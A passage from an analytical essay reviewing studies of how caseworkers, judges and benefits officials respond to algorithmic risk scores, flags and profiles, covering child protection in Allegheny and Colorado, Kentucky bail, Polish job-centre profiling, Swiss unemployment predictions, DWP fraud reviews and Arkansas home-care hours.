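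Part of the asymmetry may be practical. When zeros replaced a family's history in the score, the worker could still read that history in the county's records, and a list of past reports is hard to miss. To catch a score that is too high, she has to notice that nothing in the file accounts for it. Overlooking an injured child is also worse for her than ordering a needless visit, and she needed a supervisor's approval only when she decided not to investigate a mandatory case. Officials elsewhere have erred in the other direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who were given mistaken sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

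Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed the same data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using regression models in place of simple comparisons. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases that needed a supervisor's approval. Their first paper had argued that workers overrode the label too often for automation bias to be present, but the revised view fits the 57 percent better. They still concluded that workers usually departed from wrong recommendations, particularly when the score was too low.

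### Workers who have never decided without a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped. Many of the workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and new recruits might not acquire that skill.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, used Allegheny data up to the end of 2019 to compare senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, with junior workers, who had started later. The junior workers' decisions followed the displayed score more closely. Senior workers investigated more families, even when the score and other recorded facts were the same.

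But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for the wrong scores. So the newer workers may have given the score more weight without being any worse at compensating for its errors. Or they may have given it no extra weight, and their training may have led them to judgments closer to the model's scores. The two groups differed in more than their exposure to the tool, and the data can't separate these explanations. The question will matter more over time, because staff turnover in child protection is high and an office may eventually have nobody who has worked without a score.

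### A trial that followed the children into hospital

The Allegheny studies show whether workers departed from a wrong score, but not whether having a score led to better outcomes for children. Grimon and Mills tested this in a large, mostly white Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. For a randomly selected group of households, the team could open the score after someone read the report aloud, and then discussed the case until everyone agreed. For the other households, the team saw no score. Children stayed in the same group if their family was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams' notes show that they consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

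Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, averaging about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 for children whose teams did not. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43 percent to an increase of 2 percent. A broader index of harm, which adds five other kinds of hospital visit, including visits for drug exposure and preventable emergencies, improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

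These results are encouraging but not very firm. Grimon and Mills estimated that injuries fell by 29 percent in the January 2025 version of their paper, then lowered the estimate to 21 percent in the February 2026 version. They specified the hospital outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived. They did not specify in advance how to combine the six outcomes into an index, and a simple count of harm-related visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). A small number of children account for much of the apparent benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool kept about 20 children out of the worst-off one percent.

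The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-score children more often. In both groups, they were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as one with a low score, so they did not get these results by following the score. This is understandable, because the new allegation often determines whether a team investigates. The agency had also already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest scores within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

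When teams used the tool, they chose different children to investigate within each level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The children whom teams using the tool chose not to investigate also later suffered somewhat less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

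Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort. Social workers normally piece together a family's history from scattered records during the meeting, and a number that summarised it would let them concentrate on what was new. There is some support for this in the notes, where teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "prior", "new" and "immediate". The reductions in harm came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained words like "unclear" or a question mark.

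Another possible explanation is that any number on the screen, high or low, would have reminded the teams to think about history. The score failed to load in 11 percent of the cases that should have had one, and the children in those cases did no better than the control group. This makes that explanation less likely, but Grimon and Mills do not rule it out.

Black children with low scores are an exception to the finding that teams did not move towards the score. When teams could not see the score, they investigated these children about 60 percentage points more often than other low-score children, but the rates were similar when they could see it. Seeing a low score seems to have corrected an unjustified suspicion, although the trial included only 170 Black children and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

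Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have required investigations for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool were free to disregard the score, yet they had already found most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught.

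### Teams that saw the score last

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county had only recently introduced its tool and gave it to randomly selected teams, so only some of the reports came with a score. Those teams had instructions to review the family's history and the new report, reach an assessment, and only then open the score and take it into account.

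By that point the score could add little. When it matched the team's view, somebody remarked that it sounded about right and they moved on. Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed them. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. When the score differed from their view, they usually looked for faults in it. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or a parent's drinking, or that it left out a new stepfather or a counsellor who was already involved.

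Many of these objections were valid, because the model did leave out the new report. Others were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records had raised some scores, but the model did not use those records. One team dismissed a score of 19 for a boy with suspected neglect, and a caseworker pointed out that he did get soap to wash with, even if only small pieces. She may have been right that the case fell below the legal threshold, but the example also shows how easily a team can find a reason to keep a decision it has already made.

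Eiermann and colleagues found two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had been ready to attribute unexplained cuts to scratching but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the second, a team had declined to open a new investigation into alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case so that someone would talk to the family.

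In a regression, the researchers found no significant association between the scores and the final decisions (p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anybody's mind. This is weak confirmation, because Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between score and decision in a county where the tool did seem to change which children the teams investigated. The transcripts are better evidence, although the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them and there were only 207 reports. A wider trial in the same county, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, did find a slight increase in investigations of high-risk cases, as Eiermann and colleagues note. According to Grimon and Mills, pandemic disruption and the trial's design left it too weak to show any effect on the children.

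### A score that was available only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a limitation in its computer system, the county could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The dataset has about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a report.

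Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams with the tool investigated somewhat fewer low- and medium-risk families, and sent more of the low-risk families they pursued to a gentler, informal assessment. Investigations of high-risk families did not increase. The effects faded over time even though use of the tool seemed to grow. They suggest that the teams either learned to judge risk as the tool does or stopped paying attention to it, but their data don't show which.

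The evidence is weaker than the 130,000 suggests, partly because the main regressions use only 6,845 observations. Relative to the lowest-risk group, the estimated drop in investigations of low-risk families shrinks from 13 percentage points to 7 when the researchers control for other differences, and is then only marginally significant. The paper describes a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon teams, but its discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. The two sets of teams also handled somewhat different reports. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of their reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, so the reported reduction depends on the statistical adjustments.

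Another test in the paper is more relevant to anchoring. The screen showed a colour as well as a number, and families just above and just below a colour boundary had almost the same predicted risk. Investigations rose at the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high"). They did not change at two of the other three boundaries, and unexpectedly fell at the lowest one. With four boundaries tested, a single result in the expected direction could be luck.

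### Why the counties might differ

| Study | When workers saw the score | Who decided | What a high score required | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues (Allegheny) | After the call, before deciding | A call worker | A supervisor's approval not to investigate, from 18 up | More investigations of high-risk cases |
| Grimon and Mills (large Colorado county) | After hearing the report, before discussing it | A team of about five | Nothing | Same number of investigations, different children |
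| Eiermann and colleagues (Douglas) | After a first assessment | A team | Nothing | Two decisions |
| Haim and Vaithianathan (western county) | During the morning meeting | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers | Nothing | Slightly fewer low-risk investigations, for a time |

Workers shifted most clearly towards investigating high-score families in Allegheny, the only county where a high score came with a default decision. Elsewhere a high score was only information, and teams mostly did not investigate more high-score families because of it.

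The two named Colorado studies may have reached different results because teams saw the score at different points. Grimon and Mills's teams saw it before they began to discuss the case, when it could still affect what they talked about. The Douglas teams saw it after they had committed themselves. But the studies also differ in size, in how long the tool had been in place and in what the researchers measured, so the timing may not be the reason. Allegheny's workers had also heard the whole call before the score appeared, and the score still influenced them.

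Team discussion explains little of the variation, because three of the four counties used teams and got different results. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals, but when they compared larger teams with smaller ones, they found no clear difference in how much the children benefited.

Workers in all four counties could look at the family's records. This is probably why Allegheny's workers caught so many scores that were too low, since the fault affected the inputs to the score but not the records on their screens. It also means none of the studies shows what happens when officials have only the score.

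There is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. The three Allegheny papers analyse largely the same decisions. The other samples seem to come from different places. Grimon and Mills name Douglas as the site of an earlier version of the tool, so it can't be the county they studied. The county in the morning-and-afternoon study got its tool more than a year after Grimon and Mills's trial began, and 17 percent of the children in its sample were Black, compared with under 4 percent in theirs. Even so, the three western models were built with the same statistical method to predict the same outcome.

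The people who build the tools have also helped evaluate them. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, is a co-author of the morning-and-afternoon study. Her research centre gave Grimon and Mills the scores and the record of which group each family was in, and their trial is part of a research programme she helps lead. Alexandra Chouldechova, a co-author of all three Allegheny papers, worked with Vaithianathan on the 2020 hospital study. Eiermann and colleagues did not help develop the Douglas tool. Such ties are common where an agency's data are hard to obtain, and the developer's own study reports modest effects and serious problems. Still, the most favourable result comes from a trial with links to the developer, and no second trial has confirmed it.

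### From investigations to benefits

The Allegheny results suggest that benefits officials can catch a wrong score if they have independent information about the case. The NDIS delegate has the therapist's letter, and without it she would have little reason to doubt the A$60,000 package.

The asymmetry may carry over too, but its direction would depend on which mistake the agency most wants to avoid. Child protection workers fear missing a child, so they question low scores. SNAP's financial penalties give a caseworker little reason to doubt a flag. A delegate under pressure to control spending might question a package that looks too generous and let a meagre one through. In the last two cases, the errors most likely to go uncorrected would be those that hurt the claimant. This is an inference from the child protection studies, which did not test it.

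Grimon and Mills's result is harder to apply to decisions about eligibility or care budgets. The teams they studied could use the score as a summary of the past because they knew it left out the new report, and their job was to judge that report. An eligibility result or care budget calculated by an algorithm is a proposed answer to the same question the official has to decide, often based on the same facts. The official may not know what, if anything, the algorithm left out.

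Child protection teams also make a yes-or-no decision, and they have staff for only so many investigations. Investigating one family probably means not investigating another, which limits how much a score can change the total. An algorithm that sets budgets too low, by contrast, can reduce every claimant's support at once. Anchoring experiments usually put the first number and the final judgment on the same scale, as with the asking price and the estate agent's valuation. The delegate's A$60,000 is likewise in the unit in which she must decide, but a risk score of 17 is not an amount of anything the team hands out. None of the four counties had a score and a decision on the same scale, so their experience is better evidence about whether officials follow a warning than about how much a figure changes an award.

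## Categories and flags that come with a preset action

In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a family with the mandatory label, and scores shifted decisions more clearly there than in the other counties. Job centres and benefit agencies also attach actions to scores. Their software assigns unemployed people to categories that determine which services they can get, or flags claims, which starts a review. Officials can often change the outcome, but accepting it is much easier.

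Suppose a job counsellor's screen shows a category that rules out training for a man she thinks would do well on a welding course. She can accept the category with one click, but to change it she has to type in a reason that would satisfy somebody else. If she changes it and the man drops out, there is a record that she overrode the system to send him on the course, but probably nobody will question her decision if she accepts the category and he stays unemployed for a year.

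These burdens affect which overrides she makes. She will change a category when she has a document to support the change, but not when she has only an impression from the interview, even if the impression is right. An agency may have good reason to discourage overrides if they are usually worse than the scores they replace. But it asks for reasons only when she overrides, so a careless acceptance goes through as easily as a considered one.

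### How blame changes a decision

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) mathematically models decisions in which a mistake is worse for an official if she made it against a recommendation. The paper's running example is a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant, but the model also applies to an official who must either pay a benefit claim or stop it. She can make two mistakes, stopping a correct claim or paying an incorrect one. She and her agency agree on how bad each mistake is, except that paying an incorrect claim is worse for her, but not for the agency, if the software advised her to stop it.

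She should stop a claim when the chance that it is incorrect exceeds a threshold. When the software advises stopping, her threshold is:

cost of stopping a correct claim ÷ (cost of stopping a correct claim + cost of paying an incorrect claim + additional cost of going against the advice)

If each of the two mistakes costs 1, with no additional cost, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent. An additional cost of 2 lowers it to 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percent. Suppose she thinks a claim has a 30 percent chance of being incorrect, after considering all the information in the software's advice. She would pay it if there were no additional cost, but the additional cost leads her to stop it. Over 100 such claims, she would stop 70 correct ones to catch 30 incorrect ones.

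Advice to pay has the opposite effect. If stopping a correct claim against the advice carries the same additional loss of 2, her threshold rises to 3 ÷ 4, and she will pay a claim that she thinks is 60 percent likely to be incorrect. In both cases, her decision changes while her estimate of the risk stays the same, as with the loan decisions in Green and Chen's experiment. What she knows about the claimant also matters less, because it affects the outcome only if it is strong enough to move her estimate past the shifted threshold.

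McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why an official might be reluctant to go against a recommendation. The first is institutional, since doing so may trigger an audit or a public outcry. The second is psychological. People tend to feel losses more than equal gains, and an official may compare the result of her decision with what would have happened if she had followed the advice. An agency could remove the first reason by changing its audits, but the second might remain even if nobody checked her work. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software should make no recommendation when its predictions are least certain, so that the official can use her own knowledge without having to override it. This is a theoretical result, and the paper's examples are stylised.

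Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, emphasizes that a recommendation protects those who follow it. In her model, a judge compares the blame she can expect from two choices. If she demands money for bail, the defendant may stay in jail because he can't pay. If she releases him without payment, he may miss his court date or commit a crime.

Suppose a judge must choose between demanding bail money from a defendant and releasing him without it. Demanding money has a 50 percent chance of keeping him in jail, which she counts as a loss of 2, so the expected loss is 1. Releasing him has a 15 percent chance of leading to misconduct, and she counts the blame for that as a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 1.5. She demands money. Then the state adopts a recommendation to release defendants like him, and the blame for misconduct falls from 10 to 6 because she can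 say that she followed the recommendation. The expected loss from releasing him drops to 0.9, so she releases him, although she still puts his risk at 15 percent.

Albright tests this with about 131,000 cases from Kentucky. Court staff there scored each defendant, mainly on criminal record, and could tell the judge over the phone whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for the rest. Staff calculated the risk levels as before. If judges used the recommendation only as information about risk, their decisions should have stayed about the same, because they could already learn the risk level.

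Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from judges who had not previously asked about the risk level, because the law also required them to consider it. Albright estimates that judges were already using the level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level in these cases.

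Saving effort probably doesn't explain the change, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk". Albright's results fit her explanation that the recommendation protected judges from blame, but she didn't observe blame directly. Some judges may have followed the recommendation simply because it came from the state legislature and they thought a law should guide them.

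The two models predict much the same behaviour, since in both, officials face milder consequences for a mistake if they followed the recommendation than if they overrode it. But the models imply different remedies. If officials are punished for overrides, an agency can promise not to penalise a reasonable override that turns out badly. If following the recommendation shields officials from blame, that promise will not be enough, and the agency would also have to hold them responsible for bad decisions that followed the software.

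The size of the Kentucky effect may not carry over to benefits decisions, because bail judges face more publicity than most benefits officials. A released defendant who commits a violent crime can end up on the news. A benefits official is more likely to worry about an auditor, who can find an overpayment in the file but will have trouble noticing that a claimant missed a training course they should have had.

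### Poland's three profiles

Poland's job centres offer the clearest example of officials who could change a category but almost never did. According to GISWatch, an annual publication on digital rights, the centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people and allocate different kinds of help. The law set out three "profiles of assistance" but left the method of assigning them to the software. The labour ministry refused to disclose the scoring until an administrative court ordered it to in 2016.

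Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe the questionnaire, which had 24 questions with fixed answers, each worth points. Eight answers, such as age, education, time out of work and missed appointments, came from records the job centre already held. A counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The software combined the points into two measures, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and assigned a profile.

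| Profile | "Employment potential" | Share of unemployed | What it opened or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | Fewer services, but including a subsidy for starting a business; profile II services in exceptional cases |
| II | Average | 65% | The widest range of services |
| III | Lowest | 33% | None of the regular services; only optional programmes, which job centres rarely ran, and outsourced help, which few areas had |

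The shares come from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The third profile mattered most because, in practice, most people who received it got no support, and they could not appeal against it. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the questionnaire, in case people tailored their answers, so they could not check which answers the counsellor had ticked for them. Some of the people Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed had not known that profiling was taking place.

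A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could change it on the screen and type a justification. The software recorded each change and displayed a warning in green to remind her that the ministry could see it. According to the official handbook, counsellors could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers. This guidance addressed people gaming the interview, and did not particularly encourage counsellors to change profiles they thought had been scored too harshly.

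In a 2015 letter to job centre directors, the ministry reported that counsellors had altered 0.58 percent of all profiles. Of the counsellors, 49.3 percent had altered at least one. There were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor on average in 2014, so a counsellor who altered profiles at the overall rate would change one or two. Many counsellors therefore knew how to override the system and were willing to do it, but they did it very rarely.

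Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say counsellors were reluctant partly because the justification took time to write and might attract the ministry's attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's decision to scrap the system, likewise reports that counsellors lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. If a justification took five minutes to write, changing a profile would have roughly doubled the time the counsellor spent on the person.

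Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* that staff were reluctant to overrule the profiling algorithm even though they were critical of it. This looks more like a default effect than automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters*, a later article on the same system, that researchers have concentrated on the mental limits of officials who rely too much on software. She identifies four other kinds of influence on how well staff can oversee the software, from the policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology.

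Accepting the third profile could also save counsellors work. At one job centre, they met people in the second profile as often as once a week and people in the third as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor called the third profile a big plus because "I don't have to take care of them." She believed that many people in it did not want the office's help and that she could give the time to people who did. If she had moved someone from the third profile to the second, she would have had to spend some minutes writing a justification and then hold a series of meetings.

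It is harder to say how much of the acceptance came from these pressures. No group of Polish counsellors worked without the justification and the warning, so the 0.58 percent has no comparison. The counsellors must have agreed with some of the profiles they left unchanged.

### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Some counsellors may also have agreed with a profile because they had helped to produce it. They chose how to phrase each question, whether to ask it, and which of the fixed answers came closest to what the person said. One question was what the person was ready to do to improve his chances of finding work. The possible answers, which he could not see, included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. If he said he would travel that far for a decent wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as a yes.

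Counsellors used their own judgment in handling homelessness, because it was not among the 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to finding work. They described several approaches to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if the main difficulty was that employers didn't want someone without an address, and chose a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if it was personal hygiene. Others asked about related problems that were on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring produced.

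The override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the outcome. An official who wants a different category can override the software openly and explain why, or choose a different answer and leave no sign of disagreement. The Polish system made the second option much easier. The 2022 study also found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. This discretion did not necessarily help unemployed people, as the treatment of homeless people shows. It also left false information in their files. Someone who later read a homeless man's file would learn that he faced strong competition for jobs, but not that he had nowhere to live.

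Job centres almost never changed a client's profile, but counsellors used their discretion where the rules allowed it without an override and their office gained from it. Centres with better placement figures received extra money, which they could share among staff as bonuses. The law let them offer second-profile services to people in the first profile in exceptional cases. One manager described telling employees to use this exception for motivated clients who would probably find work anyway, and called the practice "picking raisins".

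### A prediction with no action attached

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied a trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that gave caseworkers a prediction that did not determine access to any service. The canton wanted caseworkers to notice people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. The trial covered 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, job search and salary expectations, and estimated how long the person would take to find work. Software combined these answers with administrative records to make its own prediction, which it showed on a coloured "barometer" for a random half of each caseworker's cases.

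The software's prediction explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. When the software predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference was about 4 days on average. Both underestimated how long people would stay unemployed, the software by an average of 65 days and the caseworkers by 82.

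The caseworkers' beliefs had barely changed about three months later, when they gave a second estimate for 1,174 of the job seekers. In one of Arni and Körtner's regressions, each extra day in a displayed prediction was associated with a rise of about 0.05 days in the revised estimate, compared with cases where the caseworker saw no prediction. This is roughly a weight of advice of 0.05, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The predictions were so poor that about that much weight was appropriate, although the caseworkers had no way of knowing this. But by the second estimate, the caseworkers had learned a good deal about each person from their dealings, so an early influence could have faded.

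Their behaviour did change, but in a way the canton had not intended. For people with a predicted spell of 90 days or less, displaying the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. It had no clear effect on meetings for people with longer predictions, or on average across all cases. The increase ran against official guidelines, which called for fewer meetings with the most employable people.

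People with short predictions also left unemployment sooner. Displaying the prediction raised the share of them who found a job within three months by about 7 percentage points. After twelve months, the difference between this group and the others was no longer statistically clear. Arni and Körtner found no sign that the faster exits led to lower earnings or more returns to unemployment.

The extra early meetings appeared only when the prediction was on the screen. In the half of cases without a displayed prediction, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people whom they expected to find work quickly. This suggests that they were not simply choosing easy cases to make their figures look good, as the Polish manager did.

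Arni and Körtner explain this with another model of blame. Swiss job centres are scored on a performance index, half of which depends on how many days of benefit they pay, and supervisors discuss results with caseworkers. When a man is out of work for 200 days, his supervisor can't easily tell whether he was a hard case or his caseworker neglected him. If his file contains a prediction of 60 days, neglect looks more likely. In their model, the caseworker therefore treats a short prediction as a deadline and works harder on that case.

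In the simplest version of the model, effort is the share by which she can shorten the expected spell, and the least effort that avoids blame is:

minimum effort = 1 − (deadline ÷ the duration she expects without extra effort)

Suppose the deadline is the same as the prediction. If the caseworker expects a spell of 100 days and the prediction is 80, she has to cut it by 20 percent, and an early second meeting might be enough. If the prediction is 150 days, she already expects to meet the deadline and has no additional reason to act. If the prediction is 80 days but she expects 240, she would have to cut the spell by two-thirds, which probably seems hopeless, so extra effort would gain her little. The model therefore predicts the most additional effort when the software's prediction and the caseworker's own estimate are both short. For that combination, the regression coefficients add up to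 an increase of about 13 percentage points in early second meetings, the largest for any combination.

I find this plausible but far from proven. The model depends on supervisors seeing the predictions and using them to judge caseworkers, and the trial did not vary whether they could. Of four caseworker behaviours, only early meetings changed, while programme places, required job applications and sanctions stayed about the same on average. A strict deadline also does not obviously explain why early meetings changed in cases where the software had not set one. When the displayed prediction was in the middle range, 91 to 180 days, early meetings rose by about 5 points for people the caseworker expected to find work within 90 days and fell by 7 points for those she expected to take that long.

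If Arni and Körtner are right, an agency can't avoid the effects of blame by giving officials a prediction instead of a recommendation. A Polish counsellor who accepted a bad profile could blame the software, but a caseworker in Fribourg had no recommendation to blame, and a prediction that proved too short counted against her. The software's output could change what either of them did even if she didn't trust it. Many caseworkers in Fribourg largely refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory.

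### Fraud flags and the search for evidence

The preset action for a fraud flag is usually a review, which begins before any official has formed a view of the claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps to select claims for what it calls Targeted Case Reviews. The claims are for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the outcome. The claimant still has to go through the review, even if the staff member concludes that the payment is correct.

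Most reviews find no error. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the department's tools, says 21 percent find one. This figure describes reviews in general, not the performance of the new model. The department says the reviews have saved taxpayers £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. Both figures can be right, but an official who opens a selected claim should still begin by thinking it is probably correct.

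A flag makes that harder because it changes what she is looking for. On an ordinary claim, she checks whether the documents support the payment and stops when they do. On a flagged claim, she knows that something about the file made the software select it, so if the documents are clean, she may only conclude that the problem is elsewhere. If she clears the claim and it later proves fraudulent, she will have made the mistake despite a warning, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Looking for one more bank statement protects her from that. This is an inference from how defaults and blame work, and confirming it would require an experiment with fraud investigators.

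Reviewers need to know why a claim was flagged to judge whether the flag was justified. Suppose the software selects a woman's claim because £900 arrived in her account in March. A reviewer who knows this can ask about the money, learn that her sister was repaying a loan, and close the case. Without the reason, the reviewer has no particular suspicion to test, and the £900 is one of a hundred transactions that might look odd. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, officials reportedly weren't told why a risk model had selected the files they checked. They could search a family's papers for grounds for suspicion, but they couldn't find out whether the model had selected the family for a good reason.

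Giving reviewers the reason also has a drawback, because a reviewer told to look at the £900 may overlook an error in the rent, including one that has left the claimant underpaid. This is a form of automation bias, though it seems a smaller problem than an open-ended search.

The DWP says it has to keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. That is a reason to withhold them from claimants, who might use them to avoid detection, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from the department's own reviewers. The statements that IBTimes UK reports don't make clear whether reviewers learn why the model selected a claim, or whether the department mixes randomly chosen claims in with the selected ones.

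If reviewers also received randomly chosen claims and could not tell them apart from those the model selected, being sent for review would be weaker evidence against a claim. The department could also use the random claims to check whether the model finds errors better than chance, which is impossible if staff examine only the claims it selects.

Even a comparison with random claims can mislead if the reviewers know which claims were flagged. Suppose 20 percent of flagged claims and 20 percent of random claims contain an error, so the flag is useless. Reviewers search the flagged claims thoroughly and find 80 percent of the errors, but check the random ones quickly and find 40 percent. They will report errors in 16 percent of flagged claims and 8 percent of random ones, so flagged claims will appear twice as likely to contain an error.

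According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. If reviewers check flagged claims more closely than others, the department's records will show more errors in these groups even when the true error rates are equal. A new model trained on those records would also flag these groups more often.

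## Assessment tools that fix the hours or the budget

Polish counsellors could change a profile if they typed a reason. Some agencies that provide home care have removed that option. An assessor fills in a questionnaire, and the software's result becomes the award. Arkansas adopted this arrangement in 2016 for disabled people on Medicaid, and Australia did so in November 2025 for older people who need help at home.

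### From an answer to an award

The assessor asks a person set questions, such as whether they can get out of bed alone, and records each reply as a code. The software uses the codes to assign the person to a class, and each class carries a fixed number of hours or sum of money.

The assessor uses her judgment when she codes the answers. A man may say that he manages the shower while his daughter says he hasn't washed for a week, and the assessor has to choose a number. After that, she has no say in how many hours he gets, and nobody asks whether they will be enough for him.

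A change in one code can remove many hours of care, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool has four questions, on getting out of bed, using the toilet, washing and eating, each coded from 0 (no help) to 5 (fully dependent). A total of 8 to 11 gives 18 hours of care a week, and a total of 12 to 15 gives 32. A man with codes of 3, 3, 4 and 2 has a total of 12, so he gets 32 hours. A year later, a different assessor arrives at lunchtime, sees him eat a sandwich without help, and codes eating as 1. His total is now 11, and he loses 14 hours a week, although he still can't cut up a hot meal. If the tool had given 2.5 hours per point, he would have lost 2.5 hours.

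Small coding errors therefore matter most to people near a cut-off. Suppose each code in the example has an 80 percent chance of being right, a 10 percent chance of being one point too low and a 10 percent chance of being one point too high, independently of the others. A man whose true total is 12 has about a 26 percent chance of being placed in the lower class. For a man whose true total is 14, the chance is about 0.3 percent, because at least three of his four codes would have to be too low.

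### Arkansas home care

The Associated Press (2018) reported that nurses used to decide how many hours of help disabled Arkansans on Medicaid received with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing. In 2013, the state introduced a standard assessment called ArPath, but used it only to decide who was eligible, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. In January 2016, the state merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began using ArPath to set the hours as well, in combination with a classification method called Resource Utilization Groups.

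Seven people who sued in January 2017 said the switch from nurses to an algorithm had cut their weekly hours by 43 percent on average, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The figure is the plaintiffs' own, and they sued because they had lost hours, so it is a poor guide to the average change across the programme, which served about 8,800 people.

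A circuit court temporarily blocked the new system because the plaintiffs seemed likely to succeed, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before it adopted the algorithm, and he barred its use until the department properly adopted a rule. The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it later that week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

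The following Monday, Griffen again ordered the department to stop and told its lawyers to explain why he should not hold it in contempt (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). The state Supreme Court later overturned his contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have avoided the May ruling "by running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

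Griffen's May ruling was based on public notice, so it did not settle whether the algorithm gave people the right hours. The department could still return to the same algorithm once it had followed the proper procedure. The ruling was a victory for the plaintiffs because it stopped the cuts for a time, but it did not establish that a nurse must be able to assess a disabled person and decide the hours are too few.

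The federal Medicaid agency objected to letting nurses set the hours at their discretion again. It had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. In an email that the department filed in court, a federal official wrote that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The official added that the agency had approved no alternative and would not approve a method based on professional discretion. Kemp's dissent faulted the department for not indicating, when it sought the emergency rule, that it had asked the federal agency about other methods.

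### How the Australian tool classifies a person

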